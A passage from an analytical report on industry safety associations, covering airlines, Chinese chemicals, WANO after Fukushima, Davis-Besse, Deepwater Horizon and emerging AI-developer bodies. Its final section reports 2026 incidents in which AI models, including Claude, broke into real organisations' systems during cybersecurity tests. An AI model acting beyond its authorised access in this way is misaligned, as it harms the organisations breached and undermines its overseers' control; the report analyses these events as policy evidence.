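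Ding and Li reply that many of the CAAC's reforms relied on tools that IATA had developed, so the state and the association can share the credit. This is a fair point about the audit, because a regulator that opens its airlines to IATA's auditors gains expertise that might take years to build and reduces its own inspectors' workload. Foreign airlines are also likely to trust IATA's judgement of a possible partner more than the judgement of a government that owns it. Chinese carriers needed that trust because they were joining global alliances in those years.

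The reply does not cover the measures that seem to have mattered most. Yang did not need IATA's help to delay aircraft deliveries, close routes or demand more experienced captains. Boeing and the FAA helped with the regulations. Fuller treats admitting IATA's auditors as one of Yang's reforms, alongside the exchange programmes and letting foreign investigators visit crash sites.

The CAAC deserves more of the credit, because it could have managed without IATA more easily than IATA could have managed without a strong regulator. It could have asked the FAA, Boeing or a foreign airline to inspect its carriers, at greater expense and perhaps with less credibility abroad. If the regulator had been weak, IATA could still have audited Chinese airlines, but nobody would have stopped one that performed poorly from buying more aircraft. Still, IATA's audit probably made the CAAC's work easier after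 2005.

Airlines allow a test that nuclear power does not, because some Chinese airlines were outside IATA but under the same regulator. If incidents caused by crews and mechanics fell faster at IATA's members after 2005 than at other Chinese airlines, that would support Ding and Li. National totals cannot show this difference. *Trend Analysis of Civil Aviation Incidents Based on Causal Inference* (2023) names new aircraft, training, maintenance and controllers' practices as likely influences on China's incidents, but leaves them all out of its model because some investigation reports did not give enough detail about them.

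### Responsible Care reaches China

Foreign companies brought Responsible Care to the Chinese chemical industry. In 2002 the Association of International Chemical Manufacturers, which represents multinational companies in China, agreed to promote the programme together with the China Petroleum and Chemical Industry Federation. The Chinese federation became a full participant in the international programme in 2014. A plan for small firms followed in 2018 and a trademark in 2021.

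The multinationals had good reason to help their Chinese competitors because they also ran plants in China, and an explosion at a local company could bring new restrictions on every chemical plant nearby. Their parent companies had learned this after Bhopal.

But the programme reached the weakest firms last. China had about 30,000 small and medium-sized chemical firms, and the plan for them came sixteen years after the first agreement. A reputation collective should give most of its attention to such firms. WANO, by comparison, helped the damaged Qinshan reactor at once. The two federations may have needed large companies' money and expertise before they could help small ones, but their approach looks more like that of an ordinary trade association, which starts with the companies most willing to join.

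Many firms did not report their results either. The ICCA counted more than 300 company heads at the Shanghai ceremony where China's industry signed the global charter. Even if each had led a different small firm, they would have represented only about 1% of the 30,000. An association cannot help the weakest firms if it does not know which they are, and firms with something to hide are probably the least likely to report.

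Inspections would solve that problem, but they would require a large staff. Visiting every small firm once every four years would take 7,500 inspections a year. If each inspection took five inspectors five days, roughly the effort of an early airline audit, and each inspector worked 220 days a year, the industry would need about 850 full-time inspectors, not counting time for preparation or reports. An industry as large as China's could afford them, but persuading thousands of small private companies to let them in would be much harder.

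Customers would learn very little from the Responsible Care trademark if every participant could use it whatever its safety record. If companies had to earn it, customers could prefer suppliers that displayed it, as Ford and General Motors did with ISO 14001. Responsible Care in China would then be more like a certification club.

### Fewer accidents, but two disasters

By one count, chemical accidents in China fell by more than half between 2015 and 2019. The timing is consistent with Responsible Care having helped, since the Chinese federation had become a full participant in 2014. However, there were chemical disasters in both 2015 and 2019.

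On 12 August 2015 hazardous goods exploded at a warehouse in the port of Tianjin, leaving 173 people dead or missing. On 21 March 2019 an explosion at a chemical plant in Xiangshui, in Jiangsu province, killed 78. Each counts as one accident in the statistics, the same as an accident that kills one worker. So an industry can halve its number of accidents without becoming any less likely to have a catastrophe, and catastrophes do most of the damage to its reputation.

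A logistics company ran the Tianjin warehouse, so the disaster was partly outside the responsibility of an association of chemical manufacturers. But manufacturers in Responsible Care are supposed to check the companies that store and carry their products, and members of the American programme applied this part most consistently. Xiangshui was a manufacturing accident at a private company, so it was a clearer case of the industry failing to deal with a weak link.

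Government action could also explain the fall in accidents. After Tianjin, officials stepped up inspections, and in 2017 the State Council ordered hazardous plants in densely populated areas to relocate, convert to other work or close. Closing a dangerous plant lowers the number of accidents even if no other plant improves. Some local officials and managers may also have become less willing to report small accidents as the penalties grew, though nobody could hide an explosion like the one at Xiangshui.

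Serious accidents continued after the trademark arrived:

| Date | Place | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Shanghai | Fire at a Sinopec petrochemical complex | 1 |
| January 2023 | Panjin, Liaoning | Explosion at Haoye Chemical | 13 |
| May 2023 | Liaocheng, Shandong | Explosion at a hydrogen peroxide plant of Luxi Chemical | 10 |
| May 2025 | Gaomi, Shandong | Explosion at the pesticide maker Youdao Chemical | At least 5 |

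None of these was on the scale of Xiangshui, but four accidents are too few to show that disasters have become rarer. They also suggest that small private firms are not the only ones with safety problems. Sinopec is one of the largest companies in China, and the state-owned group Sinochem controls Luxi Chemical. Large companies like these have the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation and the most money to spend on safety, but they still have fatal accidents.

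### Three Chinese industries compared

The chemical industry differs from nuclear power and airlines in almost every way that might affect safety.

| | Nuclear power | Airlines | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | A few operators | Three groups with 69% of traffic in 2019, and many smaller airlines | About 30,000 small and medium-sized firms, and some very large ones |
| Ownership | State | Mostly state | Mixed, with many private firms |
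| Foreign suppliers | Supplied reactors and trained the first operators | Supplied aircraft, training and help with regulations | No supplier with a comparable role |
| Government oversight | One specialised national regulator | One national regulator that also controlled growth | Several agencies, with much of the work left to local governments |
| Association's checks | Repeated visits by WANO | Audits for IATA | Mainly companies' own reports, which many did not send |
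| Safety record | No serious accident | Great improvement | Fewer accidents on one count, but repeated disasters |

The airline figure comes from *China turned around its air safety record, but how safe is it?*, which also describes how the State Council oversees the three groups and how the CAAC works through seven regional administrations. A regulator can get to know three airline groups well, whereas a local chemical inspector may have hundreds of companies to watch, in a county that depends on them for jobs and taxes.

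The three cases in the table cannot show which of at least five possible causes explains the differences in safety, because the causes vary together. The two industries with active outside inspectors also had few firms, state owners, foreign teachers and a single national regulator. Ding and Li can point out that the association was weakest where safety was worst, but someone who thinks associations do nothing can reply that the regulator was also weakest there.

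Yasuda's comparison supports the explanation that the regulator made the difference. He contrasts aviation, where one central agency designed and enforced its own trials, with food safety, where many local agencies ran theirs. The food agencies set up thousands of model production zones, some of them well run, but good practice did not spread to the rest of the market. Like chemicals, food has a great many small producers and divided regulators, and the result was similar. This pattern can be explained without reference to the strength of an industry association.

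His account also includes a case of shared reputation. In 2006 officials found excessive levels of carcinogens in turbot from Shandong province. Shanghai, Beijing, Tianjin and Guangdong then closed their markets to the province's farmed fish, and its turbot industry almost collapsed. Careful farmers suffered for what others had done, as the theory of reputation collectives predicts. This risk gave farmers good reason to police each other beforehand, but it was not enough because there were so many farms and no common organisation to inspect them.

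### What the chemical result means for the theory

The weak result in chemicals would count against a simple version of Ding and Li's theory, in which firms will help the weakest firms because an accident at one harms them all. After the Xiangshui explosion, local officials decided to close the entire chemical park where the plant stood, and Jiangsu planned deep cuts in the number of chemical companies, so firms that had done nothing wrong faced closure. They had as much reason as any nuclear operator to prevent a neighbour's accident, but they failed to prevent this one.

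The number of firms probably explains much of the difference. In the earlier example from Winfree and McCluskey's model, ten firms stopped improving when another dollar spent by each would still have raised each one's price by $2. With four firms the figure is $1.40. With 30,000 it is about $3,000, so a small firm would do almost nothing for the sake of the industry's reputation. Real chemical companies vary greatly in size, however, and a giant such as Sinopec would do more than the model implies.

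In an industry with thousands of firms, even a very large company would struggle to find the right one to help. When one plant out of ten accounts for most of an industry's risk, the others can send engineers there and make everyone noticeably safer. But if 30,000 firms each had a one-in-30,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the industry could expect about one disaster a year, and making any single firm perfectly safe would barely change that.

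On this reading, the chemical case limits the theory to reputation collectives with few enough firms for the members to know each other and for inspectors to visit them all. That condition is reasonable, and it follows from the economics of free-riding, not just from the Chinese results. But Ding and Li should state it in advance and say roughly how many firms are too many. Otherwise they could credit an association whenever accidents fall and blame the number of firms whenever they don't, and no result could count against the theory.

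The American chemical association had only about 180 members in the late 1990s, and researchers still disagree about whether Responsible Care made their plants safer. A small membership may therefore be necessary but not enough to improve safety. WANO and IATA also sent outsiders to look at how their members worked, which the American chemical programme did not require until 2005.

Evidence from the Chinese chemical industry could still support the theory. The industry's programme for small firms presumably reached some provinces or industrial parks before others. If accidents fell faster in the places it reached first, and local officials had not inspected those places more strictly at the same time, the programme would deserve some of the credit. Researchers could count fires and leaks as well as deaths, since fires and leaks are common enough to show a change within a few years. They could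 also study places where safety did not improve, which Ding and Li left out.

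## Accident inquiries: what associations missed and what secrecy costs

After a serious accident, investigators can often read documents and question managers that researchers would never reach. They learn what the company knew and sometimes what an association had told it. But inquiries give a biased picture of how well associations work, because they cover only accidents that happened. If an association's reviewers prevented nine accidents out of ten, inquiries would examine only the tenth. Inquiries are more useful for finding out how a danger got past the reviewers and whether other plants had the same weakness.

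### Fukushima and the limits of WANO's reviews

TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, belonged to WANO. WANO does not publish its reviews, so the public cannot read what its teams told TEPCO before the tsunami of March 2011. WANO later admitted gaps in its work, which World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO* lists as emergency preparedness, the management of severe accidents, the storage of used fuel at plants and, to some extent, design. All of these mattered at Fukushima, where the plant's design left it open to flooding and staff then had to cope with several overheating reactors and with pools of used fuel.

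According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), preliminary simulations in 2008 suggested that TEPCO had seriously underestimated the danger from a tsunami. TEPCO did not follow them up, and it told its regulator about them only on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. Japanese operators also knew that a French plant, Blayais, had flooded in 1999 and that European plants had since strengthened their defences.

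In October 2012 TEPCO admitted that it had played down the tsunami risk, partly because it feared damage to its reputation and having to shut the plant until it had made improvements (Yahoo News, *Fukushima operator admits downplaying tsunami risk*, 2012). This is a problem for the theory of reputation collectives, which assumes that companies worried about their reputation will remove dangers. TEPCO's worry gave it a reason to hide one, because strengthening the plant's defences would have shown the public that they had been too weak.

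Other Japanese operators had a similar reason to keep quiet. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) describes a "safety myth", in which the government, the industry and the regulators insisted that nuclear power was completely safe. A company that admitted a danger at one plant would have cast doubt on the others.

Japan's regulator gave WANO little support. It was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and retired officials took jobs in the industry. The Japanese parliament's inquiry found that the regulator had let operators apply rules voluntarily. TEPCO had also admitted to falsifying reports to the regulator in 29 cases between 1988 and 1998. At Peach Bottom, INPO's warnings had little effect until the NRC closed the plant. Even if WANO's reviewers had issued similar warnings, nobody in Japan was likely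 to close a plant in response.

In *Post-Fukushima WANO*, a talk he gave as WANO's managing director, Felgate (2011) asked, "Did WANO fail?" His slides left the question open but reported several shortcomings. WANO had reviewed every station in the world at least once, but it had missed its goal of a review every six years at 21 stations, some of which went 10 to 13 years between reviews. About 30 reactors reported no events, although WANO expected one report per reactor each year. In 2010, 62% of the most important events were directly related to lessons the industry already had.

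Felgate also acknowledged that the gap between the best and worst quarters of the industry had not closed, although a reputation collective should narrow it. The weakest plants may still have improved. WANO's indicators rose over 20 years, and if the gap stayed the same, the worst plants improved along with the best. But the indicators had levelled off in the last five of those years.

The talk's most useful evidence comes from plants that had no accident. Six days after the tsunami, WANO asked its members to check whether their reactors could survive floods, earthquakes and a total loss of power. Every commercial plant except TEPCO's two at Fukushima replied. The replies included 218 findings that equipment needed after an earthquake was not built to withstand one, 203 that procedures were missing or needed work, and 79 that equipment was unavailable or did not work. All these weaknesses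 had remained despite WANO's earlier reviews, so the problem went well beyond TEPCO. But WANO found them within months, in countries that had no common authority able to order such a check.

### How far WANO carried out its reforms

WANO maintained that the accident "was not a failure of WANO". It appointed 14 senior industry figures, most from its own members, to recommend changes, so nobody independent judged its part in the accident. In October 2011 the members unanimously approved the recommendations at a meeting in Shenzhen, China. WANO would review plants more often and cover emergencies as well as prevention. It would also review every member's headquarters within six years. The headquarters reviews addressed a weakness, because the worst decisions at both TEPCO and Peach Bottom's owner came from senior managers.

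WANO made the most progress in expanding its existing work. By 2013 it had made the four-year review cycle compulsory, but Nuclear Engineering International reported that WANO's centres in Moscow, Paris and Tokyo needed more staff to keep to it. Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past* later reported WANO's assurance that every member would have a headquarters review by the end of 2017 and that members were reporting more events.

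WANO also did more to check new reactors before startup, and later carried out such a check at Tianwan despite the pandemic. It opened an office in Hong Kong for the team that does these reviews, because it expected most of them to be in that region (WANO 2015). It also began to grade plants from 1 to 5, as INPO does. Chief executives now discuss the industry's performance at WANO's closed general meetings, so WANO has copied much of the peer pressure that INPO uses on American companies.

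Design was harder to review. In 2013 WANO had still not settled which aspects of design it would examine, and said it needed to be "very thoughtful and selective". Its caution is understandable, because engineers from another plant can watch a control room crew and recognise bad habits, but they can't judge the height of a possible tsunami without specialists. Correcting a design flaw may also cost the owner far more than correcting bad habits, and criticising a design may contradict the regulator that approved it. But a reviewer who looked only at how well TEPCO's staff ran the plant could have missed the risk of the tsunami that destroyed it.

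Nearly all this information comes from WANO and describes its activities. More frequent reviews give inspectors more chances to find a fault, but nobody has measured whether the reforms made serious accidents less likely.

### Davis-Besse: a hole that two overseers missed

In March 2002 an inspection of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found a hole about the size of an American football in the lid of the reactor vessel. As the Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains, cooling water had seeped out through cracks and evaporated, leaving boric acid that ate into the metal. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, called it the most serious safety issue for American nuclear power since Three Mile Island.

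The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power in a Warming World* (2007) reports that less than a quarter of an inch of stainless steel was holding back the cooling water, and that debris from a rupture would probably have blocked the pumps needed to cool the core. It also cites an estimate by researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that the plant had been about 230 days from disaster, or 150 on more cautious assumptions.

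The leak had probably begun in 1995. INPO inspected plants about every two years, so its teams should have visited Davis-Besse about three times while the leak continued. INPO's confidential evaluations from those years would show whether the inspectors didn't look closely enough to notice the signs of a leak, or reported them but peer pressure was too weak to make the company act. We can't tell from the hole alone which failure occurred, and the two need different remedies.

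An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. Only two similar cases had occurred before, both in 1987. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the task force's work, blames the NRC, the owner and the industry for not following up on relevant experience. It does not single out INPO, but part of INPO's job is to make sure plants learn from each other's experience, so it must bear some of the responsibility.

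The NRC did at least as badly and, unlike at Peach Bottom, did not stop the plant in time. In the autumn of 2001 its staff were so concerned about cracks that they drafted an order to shut the reactor down. Its managers instead let the plant run until a planned refuelling stop about six weeks after the end of the year. The NRC's own inspector general found that they had done so largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

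INPO then sent its members a confidential report on the causes, and someone leaked it to the New York Times in November 2002. *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002) reported that INPO blamed the owner for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other companies might be doing the same. INPO was willing to criticise its own industry in private, but people living near those companies' plants would not have heard the warning without the leak.

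The owner replaced the lid, repaired two backup systems and proposed to install a leak-detection system. About a dozen plants in Europe and Canada had used this system for a decade, but no American plant had it. INPO and WANO exist to spread good practice, so the delay suggests that hearing of a better method is often not enough to make a company pay for it. The NRC was reluctant to require the system without weighing its costs, and its officials suggested that INPO might promote it instead.

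Davis-Besse also drew attention to safety culture, meaning how far the people in an organisation put safety ahead of other goals. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 503rd Meeting* (2003) records a day-long workshop on the subject. George Apostolakis, the committee member in charge, admitted that he still did not know what a good safety culture was. The NRC had earlier ended its research on safety culture because it was unclear where the work would lead. According to the National Research Council, the policy statement on safety culture that the NRC issued in 2011 set no specific requirements, and the industry, through INPO, developed ways to assess culture. The regulator thus left much of the practical work to an association that had also failed to prevent the damage at Davis-Besse.

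Davis-Besse was an extreme case of a more common problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted 36 occasions between 1979 and 2006 when an American reactor shut down for at least a year to restore its safety. Nearly all must have involved INPO members, since every operator belonged from the start. Without INPO there might have been more such shutdowns, or some of the reactors might have kept running with their faults. Still, many members let problems build up for years, including in the 1990s, when INPO had been inspecting them for more than a decade.

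The same report casts doubt on how much insurance adds to INPO's influence. In 2005 sites with one reactor paid an average of $400,000 for liability cover, about 0.2% of their operating costs. Even if a bad grade from INPO had doubled the premium, the owner would have paid far less than the $10m a simple emergency shutdown can cost. This comparison leaves out the separate insurance for damage to the plant and the threat of losing cover altogether.

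### Deepwater Horizon and the oil industry's association

Before the *Deepwater Horizon* exploded in 2010, BP reported that its injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. Yet *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the oil spill commission's report, describes a series of serious accidents at the company in those years, including an explosion that killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005. Investigators of the explosion found that BP measured and rewarded the prevention of personal injuries but gave too little attention to the risk of fires and explosions. An industry association that compared its members' injury rates might therefore have treated BP as a good example for the others.

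The oil industry had no equivalent of INPO to look more closely. Its main American association, the American Petroleum Institute (API), both wrote technical standards and lobbied for the industry, a combination the commission criticised. An association that tells the government new rules are unnecessary will find it awkward to publish a standard that shows how much more companies could do.

The commission therefore proposed a safety institute modelled on INPO. Bill Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, told Reuters that any such body would come in addition to strong federal regulation (the story was carried by Claims Journal). Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* quotes the commission's report as calling the institute "a supplement to government oversight".

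Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* explains why INPO's methods would be hard to transfer to the oil industry. The industry has more companies, moves its equipment from place to place and drills wells in many different ways. Oil executives who act together risk breaking competition law, and they have more trade secrets to protect than regulated utilities do.

Oil companies also hire contractors to do much of the dangerous work. Nine of the 11 people who died on the rig worked for the drilling contractor Transocean. The cement that another contractor, Halliburton, supplied for the well repeatedly failed Halliburton's own laboratory tests. An institute that inspected only well owners would miss much of the risk.

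Michael Morris, the utility chairman who credited INPO with making him pay more attention to safety, thought a similar body would have shared lessons about well pressure and drilling "long before" the disaster. It might have, because eight months earlier a well off Australia, also cemented by Halliburton, had blown out after its cement seal failed. But Davis-Besse is a reason for caution, because American nuclear companies had INPO and still failed to act on corrosion first seen 15 years before.

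API responded to the disaster by founding the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011. The Center admits contractors as well as oil companies, which addresses one weakness of the proposal. It promotes safety management systems and accredits the firms that audit them. Federal rules require these audits, so much of the pressure on companies comes from the government. API separated the Center from its lobbying but set it up within its own organisation, so it lacked the independence that INPO has from the nuclear industry's lobbyists.

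The Center publishes combined safety figures for its members. Like the chemical industry's figures, they don't show what would have happened without the programme. Because the figures are combined, outsiders also can't tell which companies are doing badly or whether the Center has helped them.

INPO and WANO keep safety work apart from lobbying, which removes one conflict of interest. But their members all depend on public confidence, so both associations still have some interest in appearing effective. When WANO announced its reforms in 2011, it said that knowing such a body existed should improve public confidence.

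### The argument over confidentiality

In World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators*, WANO's then chief executive, Peter Prozesky, argues that secrecy makes reviews tougher, because reviewers can be "far more aggressive and forthright" if they know that nobody outside will read their criticism. Like INPO, he also expects secrecy to make plant staff more open about their weaknesses.

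American law allows this secrecy. INPO gave the NRC copies of its reports on events at plants, on condition that the NRC not release them. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the NRC could withhold them, because the government may keep commercial information secret if a company provides it voluntarily and would not normally make it public.

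The group had warned that agencies and companies could now avoid disclosure by agreeing to treat information as voluntarily provided, even where the agency could demand it. The court replied that the law did not require agencies to use their powers to make as much information public as possible. The court's test depends on what a company normally does with its information, so an association that has always kept its reports secret can continue to do so, whether or not secrecy improves safety.

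Researchers could test whether it does. The IAEA reviews some of the same plants as WANO but publishes its reports, and the two organisations share methods and sometimes staff. If WANO's private reports regularly described serious faults that the IAEA's public ones left out or softened, Prozesky would have a strong case. WANO lets outsiders with a legitimate reason see its reports if they sign a confidentiality agreement, so researchers might be able to do such a study without publishing the findings on any one plant.

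The Union of Concerned Scientists objects that WANO answers to neither governments nor the public and does most of its work out of public view. The group accepts the main premise of the theory of reputation collectives, writing that the industry is "held hostage to the industry's worst performers". American law also makes the firms share the cost of a major accident. In 2007, if damages exceeded the owner's insurance, the owners of other reactors would have had to pay up to $100m for each reactor they owned. But unlike Ding and Li, the group wants an international regulator that could punish violations, with some public oversight.

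There is also evidence that openness can help. In 1974 members of an NRC appeal board wrote that outsiders who took part in licensing hearings had been the first to raise many substantial safety issues. But those hearings were about whether to license a plant, and outsiders can study a plant's plans. They would find it harder to judge how well a crew works at night, and the crew might behave differently if newspapers could report its mistakes.

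Fair treatment can also encourage candour without secrecy. The National Research Council notes that an American plant can record more than 100 problems a day, most of them minor. It argues that operators will disclose small problems more readily if they trust the regulator to treat them fairly. Incident reports at British Airways rose for a similar reason after the airline promised not to punish staff for mistakes.

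Secrecy does more harm where operators face few other outside checks. In the United States, the secrecy of INPO's reviews matters less because the NRC also inspects plants, publishes its assessments and can close a reactor. In Japan before 2011, a private review was one of the few outside checks on TEPCO, and the public could not find out whether it was any good. The Union of Concerned Scientists' objection is therefore strongest for countries with weak regulators. Those countries are also the least likely to accept an international regulator.

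After Fukushima, WANO's governors debated at length whether to publish reviews. They decided that WANO could be open about why and how it works but would keep its findings private. According to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018), the association came to use "visibility" to mean telling the public about its mission and "transparency" to mean sharing information among members.

WANO could publish more without giving up the candour that Prozesky values. Felgate's slides did not name the stations that were overdue for review or the reactors that had reported no events. Naming them would have let governments and neighbours ask why a plant had gone so long without a review, without revealing anything a worker had told a reviewer in confidence.

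## AI developers: the bodies now forming in the United States and China

Ding and Li list AI models as a potential case for their theory, but they say a reputation collective could help make AI safer only if an accident at one developer came to damage the others. In the summer of 2026, several American developers disclosed safety incidents of the same kind within weeks of each other, which offers some early evidence on whether that condition holds.

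### Whom people blamed for the hacking incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed four incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Meta and Google then confirmed that their own models had entered real companies' systems during tests. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also had an incident at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

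The public seems to worry about AI companies in general. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and that 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. But the pollsters asked about the companies as a group, so respondents could not single one out. The chemical industry's polls were more useful because they showed whether people distinguished between companies.

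The White House also dealt with the developers as a group. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed a list of safety promises, including one that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker, signed it too.

Lawyers and journalists singled out OpenAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI alone over the Hugging Face incident. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking a Californian computer fraud law and argue that the model's autonomous action does not excuse the company. The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security concerns months earlier. Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, warned investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its own products.

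It is hard to conclude much from this, because so many of the leading developers had an incident. People who blame Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI alike may be blaming each for its own conduct. To show that developers share a reputation, researchers would need to find that opinion of companies that had no incident also fell. They could follow each company's public ratings, as McGuire and colleagues did for oil brands after *Deepwater Horizon*. Share prices would help less, because Anthropic had no public share price at the time, and Google and Meta earn so much from advertising that a small loss to their AI businesses would be hard to detect.

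Some executives speak as though they share a reputation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that people get "very scared" at any implication that some in the industry might not do the right thing, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). He was arguing for companies to work together, so he had reason to stress what they had in common. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, had reason to stress his company's differences from the leading American companies, which he accused of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

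The incidents were also small compared with the disasters that Ding and Li have in mind. Airlines' shares rose after competitors' minor crashes and fell after deadly ones, and AI developers may follow a similar pattern. A business that loses confidence in one developer's model can switch to another's, so a rival may gain from a minor hack. But if an AI system helped to kill thousands of people, customers and governments might turn against all the developers.

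A collective can fail even if the public only partly distinguishes one developer from another. In the earlier example of ten firms, the nine strong ones stopped gaining from helping the weak one once certificates cut their loss from an accident by a little over a quarter. A safety-conscious developer that can persuade business customers it is different may therefore prefer to advertise its own record, even if voters still distrust the whole industry.

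The developers do share the risk of regulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress for a new regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. A serious accident at any company would make such a law more likely, and the law would apply to careful companies too. Like the German nuclear utilities after Fukushima, the developers therefore have a reason to prevent each other's accidents. They also have a reason to cultivate politicians. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25m in 2025 to a political committee aligned with President Trump, according to the Straits Times. That is almost a quarter of INPO's annual budget, though we cannot tell from the amount what the couple hoped to achieve.

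### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on the safety of "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. To join, a company must develop such models and show a commitment to safety. A certification club would have a rule like this, but a collective would most want to admit a capable developer that neglected safety.

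In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws in models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company that discovered a way round its model's safeguards could warn the others before attackers tried the same method on them. The agreement resembles the exchange of incident reports among airlines. Unlike INPO's members, the developers do not have to report every important failure or act on each other's warnings.

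The Forum's progress report of February 2026 is, like IATA's statistics, an association's account of its own work. The hacking incidents of the following summer are a more independent test. If developers were exchanging information effectively, the others should have checked their test systems as soon as one discovered that its model had reached the internet. Anthropic made its first disclosure in July, but Meta confirmed its incident only in August and Google only in September.

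The order of the announcements does not prove that the exchange failed. Meta and Google may have found older incidents because Anthropic's disclosure prompted them to look, just as Fukushima prompted WANO's members to report hundreds of weaknesses in the following months. To judge that, researchers would need to know when each incident happened, when the company noticed it and when the Forum's other members heard about it. If a model broke into another company's system weeks after its developer had received a warning, the Forum would have the same problem WANO had in 2010, when most of the important events involved lessons that were already known.

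The Forum has no equivalent of a peer review. Its members have not agreed to let each other's engineers inspect their work, and their chief executives do not meet to hear how their companies rank. A developer that shared no information and fixed none of its problems could remain a member without the others knowing how badly it was doing.

### Chinese copying and the problem of universal membership

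In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also using the Forum to detect Chinese firms copying their models. The firms use a technique called distillation, in which a developer puts a very large number of questions to a competitor's model and trains a new model on the answers. A copier can spread its questions over thousands of accounts and several developers, so companies that compare their records are more likely to spot it. Two months earlier, Anthropic had accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distillation.

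This work protects the members' business, but it may also matter for safety. American developers argue that a copied model can acquire dangerous abilities without the original developer's safeguards. If they are right, copying creates the kind of weak link that should worry a reputation collective, and the theory implies that the association should admit the copiers and help them build safeguards.

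The Forum would find it very difficult to admit Chinese competitors. Its members could hardly discuss how to detect copying by DeepSeek with DeepSeek in the meeting, and they would hesitate to disclose flaws in their models to a company they suspect of copying. Admitting Chinese companies becomes harder as the Forum does more to defend its members against them.

American and Soviet operators founded WANO together in Moscow during the Cold War, so rivalry between governments does not rule out a common safety association. But Soviet and American power stations did not compete for customers. An American visitor to a Soviet control room might learn how the staff handled alarms, which had little commercial value to a utility at home. An engineer who studies how a rival AI developer tests a model may learn how the rival trained it.

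An association of American developers may not need Chinese members if the public judges the two countries' industries separately. Investors in American nuclear utilities, for example, reacted little to Fukushima. An American company could respond to a Chinese AI disaster by presenting its own products as the safe alternative. That would be harder if the Chinese model were a copy of its own.

The two governments have begun to deal with some of this themselves. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that in late September the governments agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI. This could help prevent an accident from becoming an international crisis but, unlike membership of WANO, it would not give one country's engineers access to the other's companies.

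### A standards authority modelled on FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before their release. He expected it to need substantial funding, mostly from the industry, to attract skilled staff and pay for the computing power that large-scale tests require. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

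The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported in September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had been discussing a standards body. The talks began before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called on developers to coordinate their testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the plan on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

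Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its standards would cover how developers test a model before release, how they report safety incidents and how outside auditors earn certification (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Nobody has explained how it would enforce them. The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order to provide it did not win enough support within the Trump administration. They then decided to go ahead without the government. As of early December, there was no public sign that the Authority had launched.

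Without the government, the Authority would lack the main source of FINRA's power. A 1938 law allowed associations of brokers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, and police their own members. Congress later required almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join one, which in practice means FINRA. A broker that refuses to join, or that FINRA expels, has to give up most of its business.

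FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine them or ban individuals from the industry. The SEC has to approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. The broker Alpine Securities sued FINRA, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private body can use this kind of power over companies only because a public body supervises it.

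FINRA differs from both a certification club and a reputation collective. Firms benefit from joining a club because other firms haven't joined, but nearly every broker belongs to FINRA, so membership doesn't set any of them apart. FINRA covers the whole industry, as a collective does, but because the law requires it, not because brokers fear for their shared reputation. It publishes brokers' disciplinary records, which a collective would keep private, and deals with bad firms mainly by punishing them. Expulsion also works better for FINRA than it would for a collective, because an expelled broker can no longer sell to the public.

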